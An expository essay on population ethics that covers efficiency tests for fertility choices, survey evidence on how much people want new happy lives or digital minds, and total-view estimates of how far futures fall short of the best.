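The parent likes five children best, and five is also the only A-efficient number. Compared with having nine, having five makes her better off and leaves those five children equally well off. The other four exist only in the nine-child outcome, so they don't count in the A test.

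On the P test, those four children lose something if being born is better than not being born. Moving from nine children to five therefore helps the parent but harms the four, so neither number P-dominates the other. Every number from five to nine is P-efficient. Four or fewer is not, because moving to five would benefit both the parent and the added children. If not being born were better than a life at 6, the P-efficient numbers would run from zero to five instead. The test depends only on whether a life is better than not being born, not on how much better it is.

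Adding up each person's own wellbeing favours nine children, with a total of about 57, compared with 37 for five. Each further child adds 6 to the sum and lowers the parent's own wellbeing by at most about 1.3. The sum leaves out the parent's concern for her children, because including it would count their wellbeing twice.

### Why concern per child falls

The factor 0.5 · f^0.5 comes from a form of altruism that the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro introduced in the late 1980s. In the version Golosov and colleagues use for this example, a parent's utility is

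u(own consumption) + β · f^(−η) · (sum of the children's utilities),

where β measures how much she cares about an only child, and η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly her concern for each child falls as she has more. In the illustration, both are 0.5. An only child's wellbeing gets a weight of 0.5, each of four children gets 0.25, and each of nine gets about 0.17. The total weight still rises, from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5, but much more slowly than the number of children. If η were 0, each child would get the same weight however many there were. If it were 1, the parent would care only about her children's average wellbeing, and extra children would just be a cost to her.

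In the full Barro-Becker model, children care about their own children in the same way, so a parent's concern reaches all her descendants. Córdoba and Liu (2022), in *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, write this out for a whole dynasty. With the values from the illustration, N descendants t generations later have a combined weight of 0.5^t · N^0.5. A thousand descendants ten generations later, each living as well as the founder, would together matter to her about 3 per cent as much as her own consumption. The total view would count them a thousand times as much as the founder. Existing people can therefore care about all their descendants and still give large future populations very little weight.

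### A-efficiency and what the parent wants most

A second example in the paper shows that A-efficiency is not the same as giving the parent what she wants. The parent again has 100 units, but each child takes 24 units to raise and is born with none. The parent can pass goods on to her children, and her utility is the sum of the square roots of everyone's consumption, including her own.

She most prefers to have two children. After paying 48 to raise them, she divides the remaining 52 equally, so she and the children each get about 17.3 and her utility is about 12.49. With one child, she and the child would each get 38, and her utility would be 12.33.

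The parent prefers two children, but having one is also A-efficient. The only child has 38 units and would also be alive in the larger family, so an A-improvement can't give that child less. Those 38 units and the 48 needed to raise two children leave only 14. Splitting the 14 between the parent and the second child lowers the parent's utility to 11.46, and having no children would lower it to 10. So no alternative improves on the one-child family without hurting the parent or the child.

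This argument assumes that the first child is the same person in both families. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019), in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, question that assumption with the example of a couple who plan to call their children Alex and Robin, in order of birth. If a child's identity depends on birth order, every family with children includes Alex. If Alex would inherit everything as an only child, Alex's loss from Robin's birth can prevent the two-child family from counting as an improvement. If identity depends on the date of birth, the couple could have had two different children at other times. Only the parents would then be alive in both outcomes, and they prefer two children.

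Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove that if identity depends on birth date and parents have enough possible dates to choose from, only the founder's favourite outcomes are A-efficient. Small differences in timing change who is born, so birth date seems the more realistic criterion of identity for choices made before conception. A-efficiency then gives future people no protection beyond what existing people want for them.

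### How A-comparisons can go in a circle

The changing set of people who count also makes A-domination intransitive, as Bentham's Bulldog's example of the three buttons already suggested. With more potential people, A-comparisons alone can form a complete circle. Suppose three couples could each have one child, only two of the children can exist, and everyone already alive is equally happy with each of these outcomes:

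| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 2 | 1 | not born |
| Outcome Y | not born | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome Z | 1 | not born | 2 |

Only Ben lives in both X and Y, and he is better off in Y. Only Cara lives in both Y and Z, and she is better off in Z. Only Ann lives in both Z and X, and she is better off in X. So Y A-dominates X, Z A-dominates Y, and X A-dominates Z. If these are the only options, none is A-efficient. Golosov and colleagues list this possibility as a disadvantage of A-efficiency.

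A slight change in utilities can break such a circle, because people who exist in every outcome must be exactly indifferent between them all. They can't lose at any step, and the circle ends where it began, so they can't gain at any step either. If Ann's parents were even slightly happier in X than in Y, Y would no longer A-dominate X. The *Supplement to "Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth"* uses this to prove that, under some technical conditions, an arbitrarily small change in existing people's utilities is enough to guarantee an A-efficient outcome. After the change, one outcome uniquely maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so every other outcome is worse for at least one of them.

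### Crowding and pollution

Both tests were meant for practical questions, such as whether governments should encourage or discourage births. Golosov and colleagues show that the number of children families choose is efficient on both tests if each family makes its internal decisions efficiently, takes market prices as given, and affects other families only through those prices. This holds even when land is scarce. More children push wages down and land prices up, but these changes make some people poorer and others richer without causing inefficiency.

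Pollution is different because it harms other families directly. In the supplement's model, children grow up to produce goods, and production pollutes. A tax on production can make workers take account of the pollution they cause, but parents still ignore the harm that another child's pollution will do to other people's children. So by the A test, families have too many children, and the remedy is to tax children as well as production. By the P test, the tax on children isn't an improvement if life is worth having, because it prevents some children from being born. Economists who agree about all the facts could therefore give a government opposite advice about this tax.

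The two tests agree when additional people benefit others. For example, if additional people produce knowledge that helps everyone, parents who ignore this have too few children, and a subsidy can make both existing people and the extra children better off.

### When parents have too few children

*Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2013) describes another reason why fertility may be too low. In its simplest example, people can work only when young but also need to consume when old. Children are costly, and parents get no pleasure from having them. If grown children keep all their wages, nobody has a reason to have children. But production needs workers, so without a next generation, people's savings produce nothing when they are old, and they have nothing to consume.

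If parents were entitled to part of their children's wages, they would have children and be much better off. A contract could do the same, but an unborn child can't sign one, and once she exists she has no reason to. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt prove that in their full model, where parents also care about their children, fertility is inefficiently low whenever parents would like to take more from their children, or give them less, than the law allows. Tying state pensions to the number of children solves the problem. Ordinary state pensions don't, because parents receive the same amount however many future contributors they raise.

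The result holds for A-efficiency without any assumption about the unborn. For P-efficiency, it requires assuming that being alive is always better than not being born. In both cases, the improvement consists of adding children who receive less than their siblings. The siblings lose nothing, and the parents gain because the new children cost them little. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues found that in every A-efficient outcome of their model, the youngest children in each family devote most of their income to the founder's goals. If people care only about a limited number of generations after them, some descendants have almost nothing to live on. The A test still counts creating these descendants as an improvement because it does not take their welfare into account.

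### More land, more people, the same standard of living

Córdoba and Liu ask what a benevolent planner would do in a world with a fixed amount of land. They find that more land eventually leads to a proportionally larger population, with no increase in consumption per person. Better technology has the same effect if it works like extra land. Thomas Malthus famously described poor societies this way, but here the planner would choose this outcome.

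The reason is easiest to see in a market version of their model, where families have Barro-Becker preferences. In the long run, consumption per person depends on the net cost of raising a child, after allowing for what the child will earn. For illustration, let a child cost 10 units of goods and no parental time, let labour earn half of all income, and choose the preference parameters so that long-run consumption c and the wage w satisfy

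c = 20 − w and w = 0.5 · (c + 10).

The solution is c = 10 and w = 10. The amount of land appears in neither equation. If the amount of land doubles, families are richer at first and have more children, until the population has doubled and each person again has as much land as before and consumes 10 units.

If some kinds of people cost less to raise, the planner creates more of them and gives each less to consume. This does not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, because consumption falls to zero only if the net cost of another child also falls to zero.

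Efficiency itself does not require stagnation. Córdoba and Liu prove that their planner's choices are P-efficient, and also A-efficient if the planner cares only about the initial generation, but many other outcomes can be efficient too. In their model, the population grows with the land because parents keep wanting more descendants as they get richer. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia have no such wish, so an efficient outcome for them could leave most resources unused.

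### The utility of the unborn as a social threshold

So far, the utility of not being born has meant the utility a potential person gets when she doesn't exist, which is hard to make sense of. Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?*, instead interprets it as the lowest utility a new person must have for her addition not to make society worse, when nobody else is affected. Under this interpretation, the number is a social judgement, much like a critical level, and we don't have to imagine how an unborn child feels about not being born.

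Pérez-Nievas also lets the threshold vary with how well living people are doing. The threshold must be at least as high as the utility of the worst-off living member of the new person's generation. Under this threshold, adding children who are poorer than everyone else their age does not count as an improvement, even if their parents gain.

This removes much of the case that fertility is too low. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's improvements rely on siblings who cost less to raise and are poorer, and these siblings now fall below the threshold. Many outcomes that fail the A test are therefore P-efficient, and Pérez-Nievas concludes that children's rights usually need no change. The exception is an economy that has accumulated too much capital, where a permanent transfer from each generation to the one before it could benefit the founders and leave everyone else as well off as before.

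One condition that rules out this exception is that, in the long run, raising a child costs more than the present value of the child's future earnings. Pérez-Nievas tests this condition with rough figures, assuming that 60 per cent of national income goes to labour and 25 per cent is spent on children. If investments return 6 per cent a year, the condition holds when the economy grows at 2 per cent a year but fails at 2.5 per cent, although the outcome may then still be efficient for other reasons.

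The choice of threshold also changes the answer for the parent with up to nine children. Suppose an unborn child's threshold equals the wellbeing of her living siblings, which is always 6. Moving from nine children to five no longer counts as a loss for the four who are then not born, because their threshold equals the wellbeing they would have had. The parent gains, so five P-dominates nine. Moving from four to five is an improvement for the same reason. Among families with at least one child, only the one with five is now P-efficient, rather than the whole range from five to nine, even though no one's preferences or resources have changed.

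### What the tests can settle

Efficiency tests can show that an outcome wastes an opportunity, without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. If life at 6 is better than not being born, the parent in the first example shouldn't stop at four children, whether we count only the living or everyone who might live. The tests can also identify why a society misses such an opportunity, for example because an unborn child can't sign the contract.

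A-efficiency and P-efficiency are much less useful for deciding whether a rich civilisation should create more new beings. An outcome that existing people prefer to all others is A-efficient however many flourishing lives it leaves out. P-efficiency adds a requirement only when existing people lose nothing by creating the new lives, as in a third example from the paper. With square-root utility, a parent and a potential child have 100 units each, and raising the child takes 150. Without the child, the parent's utility is √100 = 10. With the child, they share the remaining 50 units, and the parent's utility is √25 + √25 = 10. She is indifferent, so both choices are A-efficient, but having the child is the only P-efficient choice if a life at utility 5 is better than none. If raising the child took slightly more, the parent would lose a little by having the child, and childlessness would be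 P-efficient too.

Similarly, if the inhabitants of common-sense utopia could create a billion happy people without making themselves worse off, failing to do so would be P-inefficient. If creating those people would make even one inhabitant slightly worse off, failing to create them would no longer be P-inefficient. For the family that could have up to nine children, having five is efficient on both tests, even though total wellbeing is then about 35 per cent below the highest available.

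Surveys and people's choices can help show how much existing people want new beings, but how much the new beings' own lives should count is a value judgement. Pérez-Nievas argues that any extension of the Pareto test to different populations contains such a judgement. Under the A test, adding a person is neutral if nobody else is affected, even if her life would be miserable. Under the P test, the same addition is an improvement if her life is above whatever level we choose for the unborn, so the result depends heavily on that level. When several outcomes are efficient, choosing between them means deciding how much of a loss to existing people the new lives would justify, which neither test was designed to do.

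## How much existing people want new flourishing beings to exist

On a standard that counts only existing people's preferences, new beings matter only to the extent that someone wants them to exist, as Lucia and Leo may want Linda to exist. The value of a larger population is therefore partly an empirical question. It also depends on why people want new beings, because a few children are enough to satisfy some wishes, while more lives could keep adding to the satisfaction of others.

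### Three wishes for new people

Lucia might want a child of her own. She might want her family, her culture or humanity to continue. Or she might want there to be more good lives, whoever lives them.

The wish for children is satiable, meaning that a modest amount of resources almost fully satisfies it. A couple who want two children would usually be very unhappy to have two hundred. Parents may also care about distant descendants, though in the Barro-Becker form of altruism this concern grows more slowly than the number of descendants.

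The wish for continuation can also be fully satisfied, although this can take a very long time. A language survives if each generation has enough speakers, and humanity could survive with far fewer people than are alive today. Settling a second or even a tenth planet might make survival more secure, but settling a millionth would add very little.

People's wish for more good lives could be linear, so that each further unit of resources matters as much as the first, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose Lucia rates a future with N good lives at N / (N + 1,000,000). She rates a million lives at 0.5 and 99 million at 0.99, so adding more lives can raise her rating by at most another 0.01. Leo gives every good life the same tiny value. He may care less than Lucia about the first million lives, but ten billion are worth ten times as much to him as one billion. The total view is also linear in the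 number of equally good lives. If most people are like Lucia, a present-people standard gives almost no reason to use a galaxy's resources for new beings once there are a few hundred million of them.

### Should wishes about other people's lives count?

Lucia's wish to be a mother is about her own life. Her wish for her culture to survive may be partly about her own life, for instance if she is a poet who wants readers after her death. A wish for more good lives, whoever lives them, is entirely external, meaning that it is about other people's lives. Dworkin would leave external preferences out of the sum because including them counts some people's good twice and lets in prejudice. These reasons apply rather differently to people who don't exist yet.

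A standard limited to existing people doesn't count the wishes of a possible being on a distant planet, so counting Leo's wish for that being to exist doesn't double count the being's own wishes. Leo's wish is the only thing in favour of the being's existence, and excluding that wish would give the being's existence no weight. A defender of exclusion can reply that the problem is Leo's influence, because he already has a say over his own life and people with strong opinions about how to populate the universe shouldn't get an extra say over everything else.

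Prejudice is a more serious problem. Someone might want digital minds never to exist out of contempt for them, like the bigoted majority in Chang's example. A standard could exclude malicious wishes and keep benevolent ones, but many wishes against new beings are not malicious. The Forethought essay notes that, from some environmentalist perspectives, widespread settlement of other star systems would be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as a nature preserve. A standard that counts Leo's wish for more lives but not an environmentalist's wish for wilderness assumes that new lives are good, so people's preferences alone no longer determine how it values them.

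Excluding every external preference avoids this problem, but it also removes the only way a present-people standard can give weight to new beings for their own sake. A billion flourishing lives would then count only for their usefulness to existing people, even if everyone alive longed for them to exist.

Counting external preferences makes the value of the new lives depend on what existing people happen to want. Suppose 75 of 100 people favour creating a billion happy people, with a strength of 1 each, and the other 25 oppose it, with a strength of 2 each. The sum is 75 − 50 = 25, so the project is worthwhile. If the opponents come to feel twice as strongly, the sum is 75 − 100 = −25 and the project becomes harmful, although nothing about the billion lives has changed.

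### Adding one happy person

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which MacAskill and Vinding interpret very differently, provides the most direct evidence on what people want. It reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, nearly all recruited in the United States.

In one experiment, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, neither happy nor unhappy overall, and rated the addition of one person on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person, 3.08 for an extremely unhappy person, and 4.23 for another neutral person. The rating for the neutral person was above the midpoint by a small but statistically significant amount, so some of the support for adding the happy person may reflect a mild liking for additional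 people, whether or not they flourish.

A second experiment, with 369 participants, varied the size of the existing population. Participants rated adding a happy person to an empty world 5.64 on average, compared with 4.74 for a world of ten billion neutral people. One explanation is that people care less about an extra life when there are already many. Another is that they care about average happiness, which rises from nothing to the maximum when a very happy person enters an empty world but hardly changes in a world of ten billion.

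These participants did not on average share the intuition of neutrality, and a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, found similar views. Its participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent thought it morally relevant both whether the child's life would be full of happiness and whether it would be full of suffering. Only 15 per cent thought that the suffering was relevant and the happiness wasn't.

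The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the 2022 paper. One, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding about adding people, because he expected the answers to depend strongly on which other populations respondents could choose. David Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations, called the paper a strong start that needs follow-up.

The participants also didn't have to give anything up when they judged which world was better. We can't tell from an average rating of 5 whether Lucia would sacrifice a year's income so that a happy stranger could exist, or wouldn't even skip lunch. A standard that adds up preferences needs this information because it has to weigh her wish for the stranger against everything else that she and other people want.

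### From a thousand people to ten billion

If people had linear preferences, their concern would grow in proportion to the number of lives. Caviola and colleagues tested something close to this by asking about 400 participants to compare happy civilisations that differed only in size. Each would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets, with no overpopulation or resource shortages. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), participants averaged 5.12 for 1,000 versus 10,000 people, 4.33 for one million versus ten million, and 3.71 for one billion versus ten billion.

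When comparing the largest civilisations, participants slightly preferred the smaller one. Someone with a linear preference would have favoured the larger one more strongly as the populations grew, since nine billion extra happy people is a million times as large a gain as 9,000. The median participant thought the ideal population for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, far fewer than the hundred billion people in common-sense utopia.

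Some of this reluctance probably came from worries about crowding, which several participants mentioned in their comments even though the instructions had ruled out crowding. The instructions also did not specify whether other humans lived elsewhere, and someone who wants only a modest civilisation here may still want many such civilisations.

Other participants saw the same comparisons with unhappy civilisations. They preferred the smaller one every time, but their median ideal size was 100 people rather than none. Caviola and colleagues don't know why, and suggest that participants may have wanted humanity to continue for its own sake. If so, participants wanted this enough to accept a hundred miserable lives, but saw no need for more than a hundred. Public fear of extinction is weaker evidence for the same wish. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),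 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, but many of them may have been worried only about themselves and their families.

Another experiment traded numbers against happiness. Participants compared 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of +100 with a larger and less happy population. The researchers told some of them to answer quickly and others to think long and hard. An answer of 1 meant that the small population was definitely better, 4 that both were equally good, and 7 that the large one was definitely better. These are the averages for the 213 participants who judged happy populations:

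| Larger population | Total happiness, compared with the small population | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

On the total view, the larger population is better in every row. Participants agreed when its members were nearly as happy as members of the small one. But when its members were only half as happy, raising their number from 100,000 to a billion changed the average answer by less than 0.3 points. Lowering their happiness from +90 to +50 changed it by about two points.

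Many people may not have understood how much the totals differed. In a related experiment, participants compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 at +40. Both populations total 240,000, but only about a third of those who judged happy populations could work out this total. Bad arithmetic can't fully explain the preference, though, because participants who got the sums right also preferred the smaller and happier population.

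People also tend to neglect numbers when the subject isn't population ethics. Desvousges and colleagues found in 1992 that people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help birds whether they were asked about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. They may just have pictured a suffering bird and named a price, which seems more plausible than the other 198,000 birds being worth nothing to them. A flat response to large numbers can come from a satiable preference or from a failure to take the numbers in, and it's hard to tell which from a survey.

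Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people*, found somewhat more support for larger populations. In choices that traded population size against average income, participants were more likely to choose a population if it was larger. Participants also ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people leading bad, good or excellent lives. When the lives were excellent, 46 per cent ranked the larger population above the smaller one. When they were good, 35 per cent did, and when they were bad, 69 per cent ranked the smaller population higher. So fewer than half of the participants wanted many more excellent lives, even though adding them would not have lowered the average quality of life. Some participants were thinking about overpopulation, however, and "many more" did not specify a number.

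Averages also don't show how many people have unusual views. In an experiment where total and average happiness conflicted, between 7 and 16 per cent of the 482 participants, depending on the case, chose the answer that most strongly favoured total happiness. This doesn't prove that they have linear preferences over galaxies. But if some people do, they could be important in bargaining even when polls find little general enthusiasm.

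### How stable the answers are

That last experiment also shows how hard it can be to find out what someone prefers. Participants who judged happy populations compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 who were less happy and lived too far away ever to meet them. When the extra people were at +10, participants preferred to leave them out. Their average rating was 2.71 when they answered quickly and 3.39 when they reflected, where 4 again meant equally good. Afterwards, they answered a general question about whether it is good for new happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average. The average answer was 4.85, on the "good" side of the midpoint. More than a quarter of these participants favoured adding people in answer to the general question but opposed it in the concrete cases.

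A preference standard has to choose between such answers or combine them. It could use the preferences people would have after careful thought. In both experiments that compared quick with reflective answers, reflection moved people towards favouring greater total happiness. In the table above, it turned a slight preference for 1,000 people at +100 into a slight preference for 100,000 at +70. Reflection has a similar effect on choices about saving lives. Bartels (2006) found that people preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 900, and that this focus on proportions weakened when they reflected.

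So people may favor higher averages partly because of a mental shortcut, and longer reflection might lead them to care more about scale. But the shifts were small, and reflective participants still preferred 1,000 very happy people to a billion who were half as happy. Someone who spent months on the arguments, rather than a few extra minutes, might find the total view more convincing, or might encounter the Repugnant Conclusion or Fehige's case against creating new preferences and lose interest in large populations altogether.

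In a forum discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the paper's authors was also cautious about basing policy on its results. Most study participants had never thought about these questions, and their answers were often inconsistent, depended on framing and changed after more careful reasoning.

### Whether people want digital minds

None of these experiments included questions about digital minds, although building them would probably be the cheapest way to create a vast number of new lives. Surveys about digital minds mostly cover whether anyone should build them and how we should treat them if they exist.

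For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31 per cent disagreed. The researchers were much more open to building such systems, with 17 per cent agreeing and 59 per cent disagreeing. However, only about 6 per cent of invited researchers took part, so those who did may not be typical of their field.

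The public may be more opposed than these figures suggest, because Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample on Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report asking two groups of Americans the same questions in late 2024. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66 per cent in a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people and 57 per cent among 1,510 people from Prolific. The wording of the questions probably matters even more than the choice of sample, since only 31 per cent of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents supported an outright government ban.

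On a standard that includes external preferences, these answers suggest that many people's preferences would currently count against creating new digital minds, apart from any practical benefits. But their reasons can be very different. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Others may oppose digital minds out of concern that the minds themselves would suffer. Neither survey covered minds that were certain to be safe and happy, so people who support a ban might still welcome the flourishing beings that the total view favours.

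If a standard excluded external preferences, it would ignore the benevolent case for creating digital minds but keep much of the case against it. Leo's wish for happy digital minds to exist for their own sake would no longer count, but a neighbour's fear that they might kill her would still count, because it is about her own life.

People are more sympathetic to digital minds that already exist. Both groups in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues agreed more than they disagreed that an AI system with subjective experience should have respect and legal protection. They were divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake, and supported such protection much less than they did for animals or the environment. Experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within ten years of the first digital mind, and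 limited support for full civil rights.

Support for protecting digital minds is poor evidence that people want more of them, because someone can insist that any digital mind be treated well and still hope that nobody ever creates one. In the same way, someone can volunteer at an animal shelter and think that people should stop breeding dogs.

### If few people ask for it, does it matter?

Hardly anyone campaigns for a civilisation with a thousand times as many happy people. It takes several doubtful steps to get from this fact to the conclusion that a future without those people lacks nothing important.

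People may want new flourishing beings to exist without having asked for them, since most have never considered how large a civilisation should be, and no government could currently offer them a galaxy of flourishing lives. Participants in research by Caviola and colleagues thought that an additional happy person made the world better. But the same research also gives some evidence that people lack this desire, because many participants had no wish for ten billion happy people even when it would require no sacrifice.

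A preference standard could favor creating new flourishing beings even if few people support it. If the standard adds up preferences by strength, a few people who care intensely can outweigh many who care slightly. The surveys mostly count people or average their ratings, and neither method measures how much one person's wish matters compared with another's.

The largest step is from what people want to what matters. The Forethought essay points out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and other grave wrongs, and that these often weren't obvious even to the victims. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that nothing was wrong. It is even poorer evidence about beings whom nobody creates, because they can't complain whether their absence is an enormous loss or no loss at all.

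A defender of the preference standard can answer that slavery harmed even a slave who had learned to accept it, while a person who never exists isn't harmed. That may be right, but a survey of what people want can't establish it.

Public opinion also bears on the total view, because philosophers often test theories of population against intuitive judgements about particular cases, such as the Repugnant Conclusion. If well-informed people who understood the numbers and weren't worried about crowding still judged ten billion happy lives to be no better than one billion, that would count against the claim that value grows in proportion to the number of good lives. The existing experiments are only weak evidence of this kind, because some participants were still worried about crowding and many couldn't calculate the totals.

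## How large the shortfall is on the total view

On the total view, each additional planet full of happy people is worth as much as the first. We can therefore estimate how far a future falls short of the best feasible one from how much of the reachable universe a civilisation uses and how much wellbeing it gets from each part.

### Shares and efficiencies

Suppose we divide everything a civilisation could ever reach among its uses, such as homes for existing people, wilderness, or computers that run new minds. Let sᵢ be the share of resources that goes to use i. Let eᵢ be the efficiency of that use, meaning the value it produces per unit of resources divided by what the best possible use would produce. The civilisation then achieves the fraction

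s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

of the best feasible future's value, and the shortfall is 1 minus this sum. An empty galaxy has an efficiency of 0, and a use that creates more suffering than happiness has a negative efficiency.

The formula assumes that each region adds value independently of what happens elsewhere, as the total view implies at large scales. It also assumes that the best feasible future puts all resources to their best use. If that future left half of them idle, the fractions below would double but still be very small.

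Forethought puts the reachable universe at about 20 billion galaxies, containing 10^22 stars. Here is what three civilisations would achieve:

| Civilisation | Share of resources | Efficiency | Fraction of best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utopia around one star | 10^−22 | 1 | 10^−22 |
| A utopia that fills the Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 1 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 1% of everything goes to new lives at half the best efficiency | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

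The first two rows are generous, because they assume the utopias use their resources perfectly. The third row assumes that the other 99 per cent of resources produce nothing of value. A civilisation that controls everything but cares only slightly about new beings would achieve 100 million times as much as a utopia that fills the Milky Way, but would still have a shortfall of 99.5 per cent.

A civilisation could reach 50 per cent, the threshold for a mostly-great future, by putting half of all resources to the best use, or 62.5 per cent to a use with an efficiency of 0.8. With an efficiency of 0.5, it would need all resources, and with any lower efficiency it could not reach the threshold however much it expanded.

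Efficiency could therefore matter as much as scale. Forethought argues that a few uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others, just as a few cities are far larger than most. One piece of evidence is a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is rather weak, since it concerns intensity in human brains and not the resources each experience required. But minds designed for high wellbeing per unit of resources could be 100 times as efficient as ordinary happy lives. Ordinary happy lives would then have an efficiency of 0.01, and filling every galaxy with them would achieve only 1 per cent of the possible value.

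By the same arithmetic, the total view implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is nearly 10^17 times as good as a guaranteed utopia around one star. Forethought admits that such views can seem fanatical. Anyone who can't believe this result has a reason to doubt that value grows in proportion to resources. If it doesn't, the shortfall may be much smaller.

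### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom measures the shortfall in lives rather than as a fraction. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10^13 stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. One star could then run 10^25 human-like minds, and the supercluster could run 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, delaying settlement by a century means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second of delay.

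Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate that doesn't rely on digital minds. If about 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

On these estimates, if digital and biological lives are equally good, the biological population produces only 10^−15 as much value from each star as the digital one. Common-sense utopia has 10^11 people. If they all live around one star, its efficiency is 10^−14 and its share of the 10^22 reachable stars is 10^−22, so it achieves about 10^−36 of the total. If digital minds can't have wellbeing, the comparison is instead with ten billion biological humans around every star, and the fraction rises to 10^−21. The estimates of computing power are speculative and more than twenty years old, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the numbers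 being huge.

Never creating these beings is far worse on the total view than creating them late. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of a century loses one ten-millionth of it, and a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent. This is why Bostrom could treat reducing existential risk by one percentage point as worth a ten-million-year delay. His definition of existential risk also covers outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. On the total view, a common-sense utopia that never grew would count as such an outcome, even if everyone in it were delighted.

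Bostrom says his argument also works if wellbeing is a matter of people getting what they want rather than feeling pleasure, provided that each person's welfare counts fully however many others exist and that later welfare counts as much as earlier welfare.

Bostrom reaches a different result for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. If nobody alive will survive to use the resources of other stars, extinction deprives each living person of about 40 years of life, or 240 billion years in total for the population of six billion that he assumed. He considers this a very large disaster, but comparable in size to poverty, hunger and disease. The supercluster's 10^23 biological inhabitants would together live 240 billion years in less than a thousandth of a second.

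A person-affecting utilitarian could also care a great deal about settling the stars if some existing people might live long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1 per cent, and even a 1 per cent chance of an astronomically large benefit could be worth an astronomical amount. But settlement would have to happen while existing people are still alive, so a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age first. A total utilitarian, by contrast, should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

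### How many digital minds people may create

Digital minds could become numerous long before anyone settles another star system. Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts for forecasts in February and March 2025, defining a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that such minds would exist by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

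The experts' median forecast was that, if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds would have as much combined capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Capacity for welfare measures how well or badly their lives could go. The experts disagreed about whether the lives would be good, but leaned slightly towards a positive balance. Designers might build minds to be happy, but they might also neglect the minds' welfare or make them suffer during training. The efficiency of these minds in the formula could therefore be negative.

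Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to avoid relying on opinions about consciousness by counting AI systems that have several observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence and the ability to learn. A system can qualify even if it feels nothing, so his totals count candidates for moral concern, some of which may not matter morally.

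Shiller estimates the number of future digital minds in two ways. The first is to estimate how many people or firms would adopt them in each of several possible roles, from virtual friends to replacements for office workers. The second is to project the total computing power of AI chips and estimate how much of it digital minds might use. Together, these methods suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though a 95 per cent confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude.

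Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will. In his median projection, most digital minds are consumer products such as companions, personal secretaries and game characters, and people can only use so many of them. We should expect roughly this if existing people create new minds for their own purposes. Much larger populations appear mainly in less likely scenarios, where firms use digital workers or run simulations with many participants.

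Ten billion digital minds would be only 10^−15 of the number that Bostrom thought one star could power. Whether they flourished or suffered, they would matter a great deal by today's standards, but on the total view they would barely change the cosmic shortfall.

### If existing people could use everything themselves

The estimates so far assume that existing people can't get much wellbeing from most of the universe. If they could, the shortfall would shrink, since the total view does not in principle rule out a few people living enormously long lives. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) explains that on theories based only on total welfare, the choice between longer lives and new people depends entirely on which produces more welfare.

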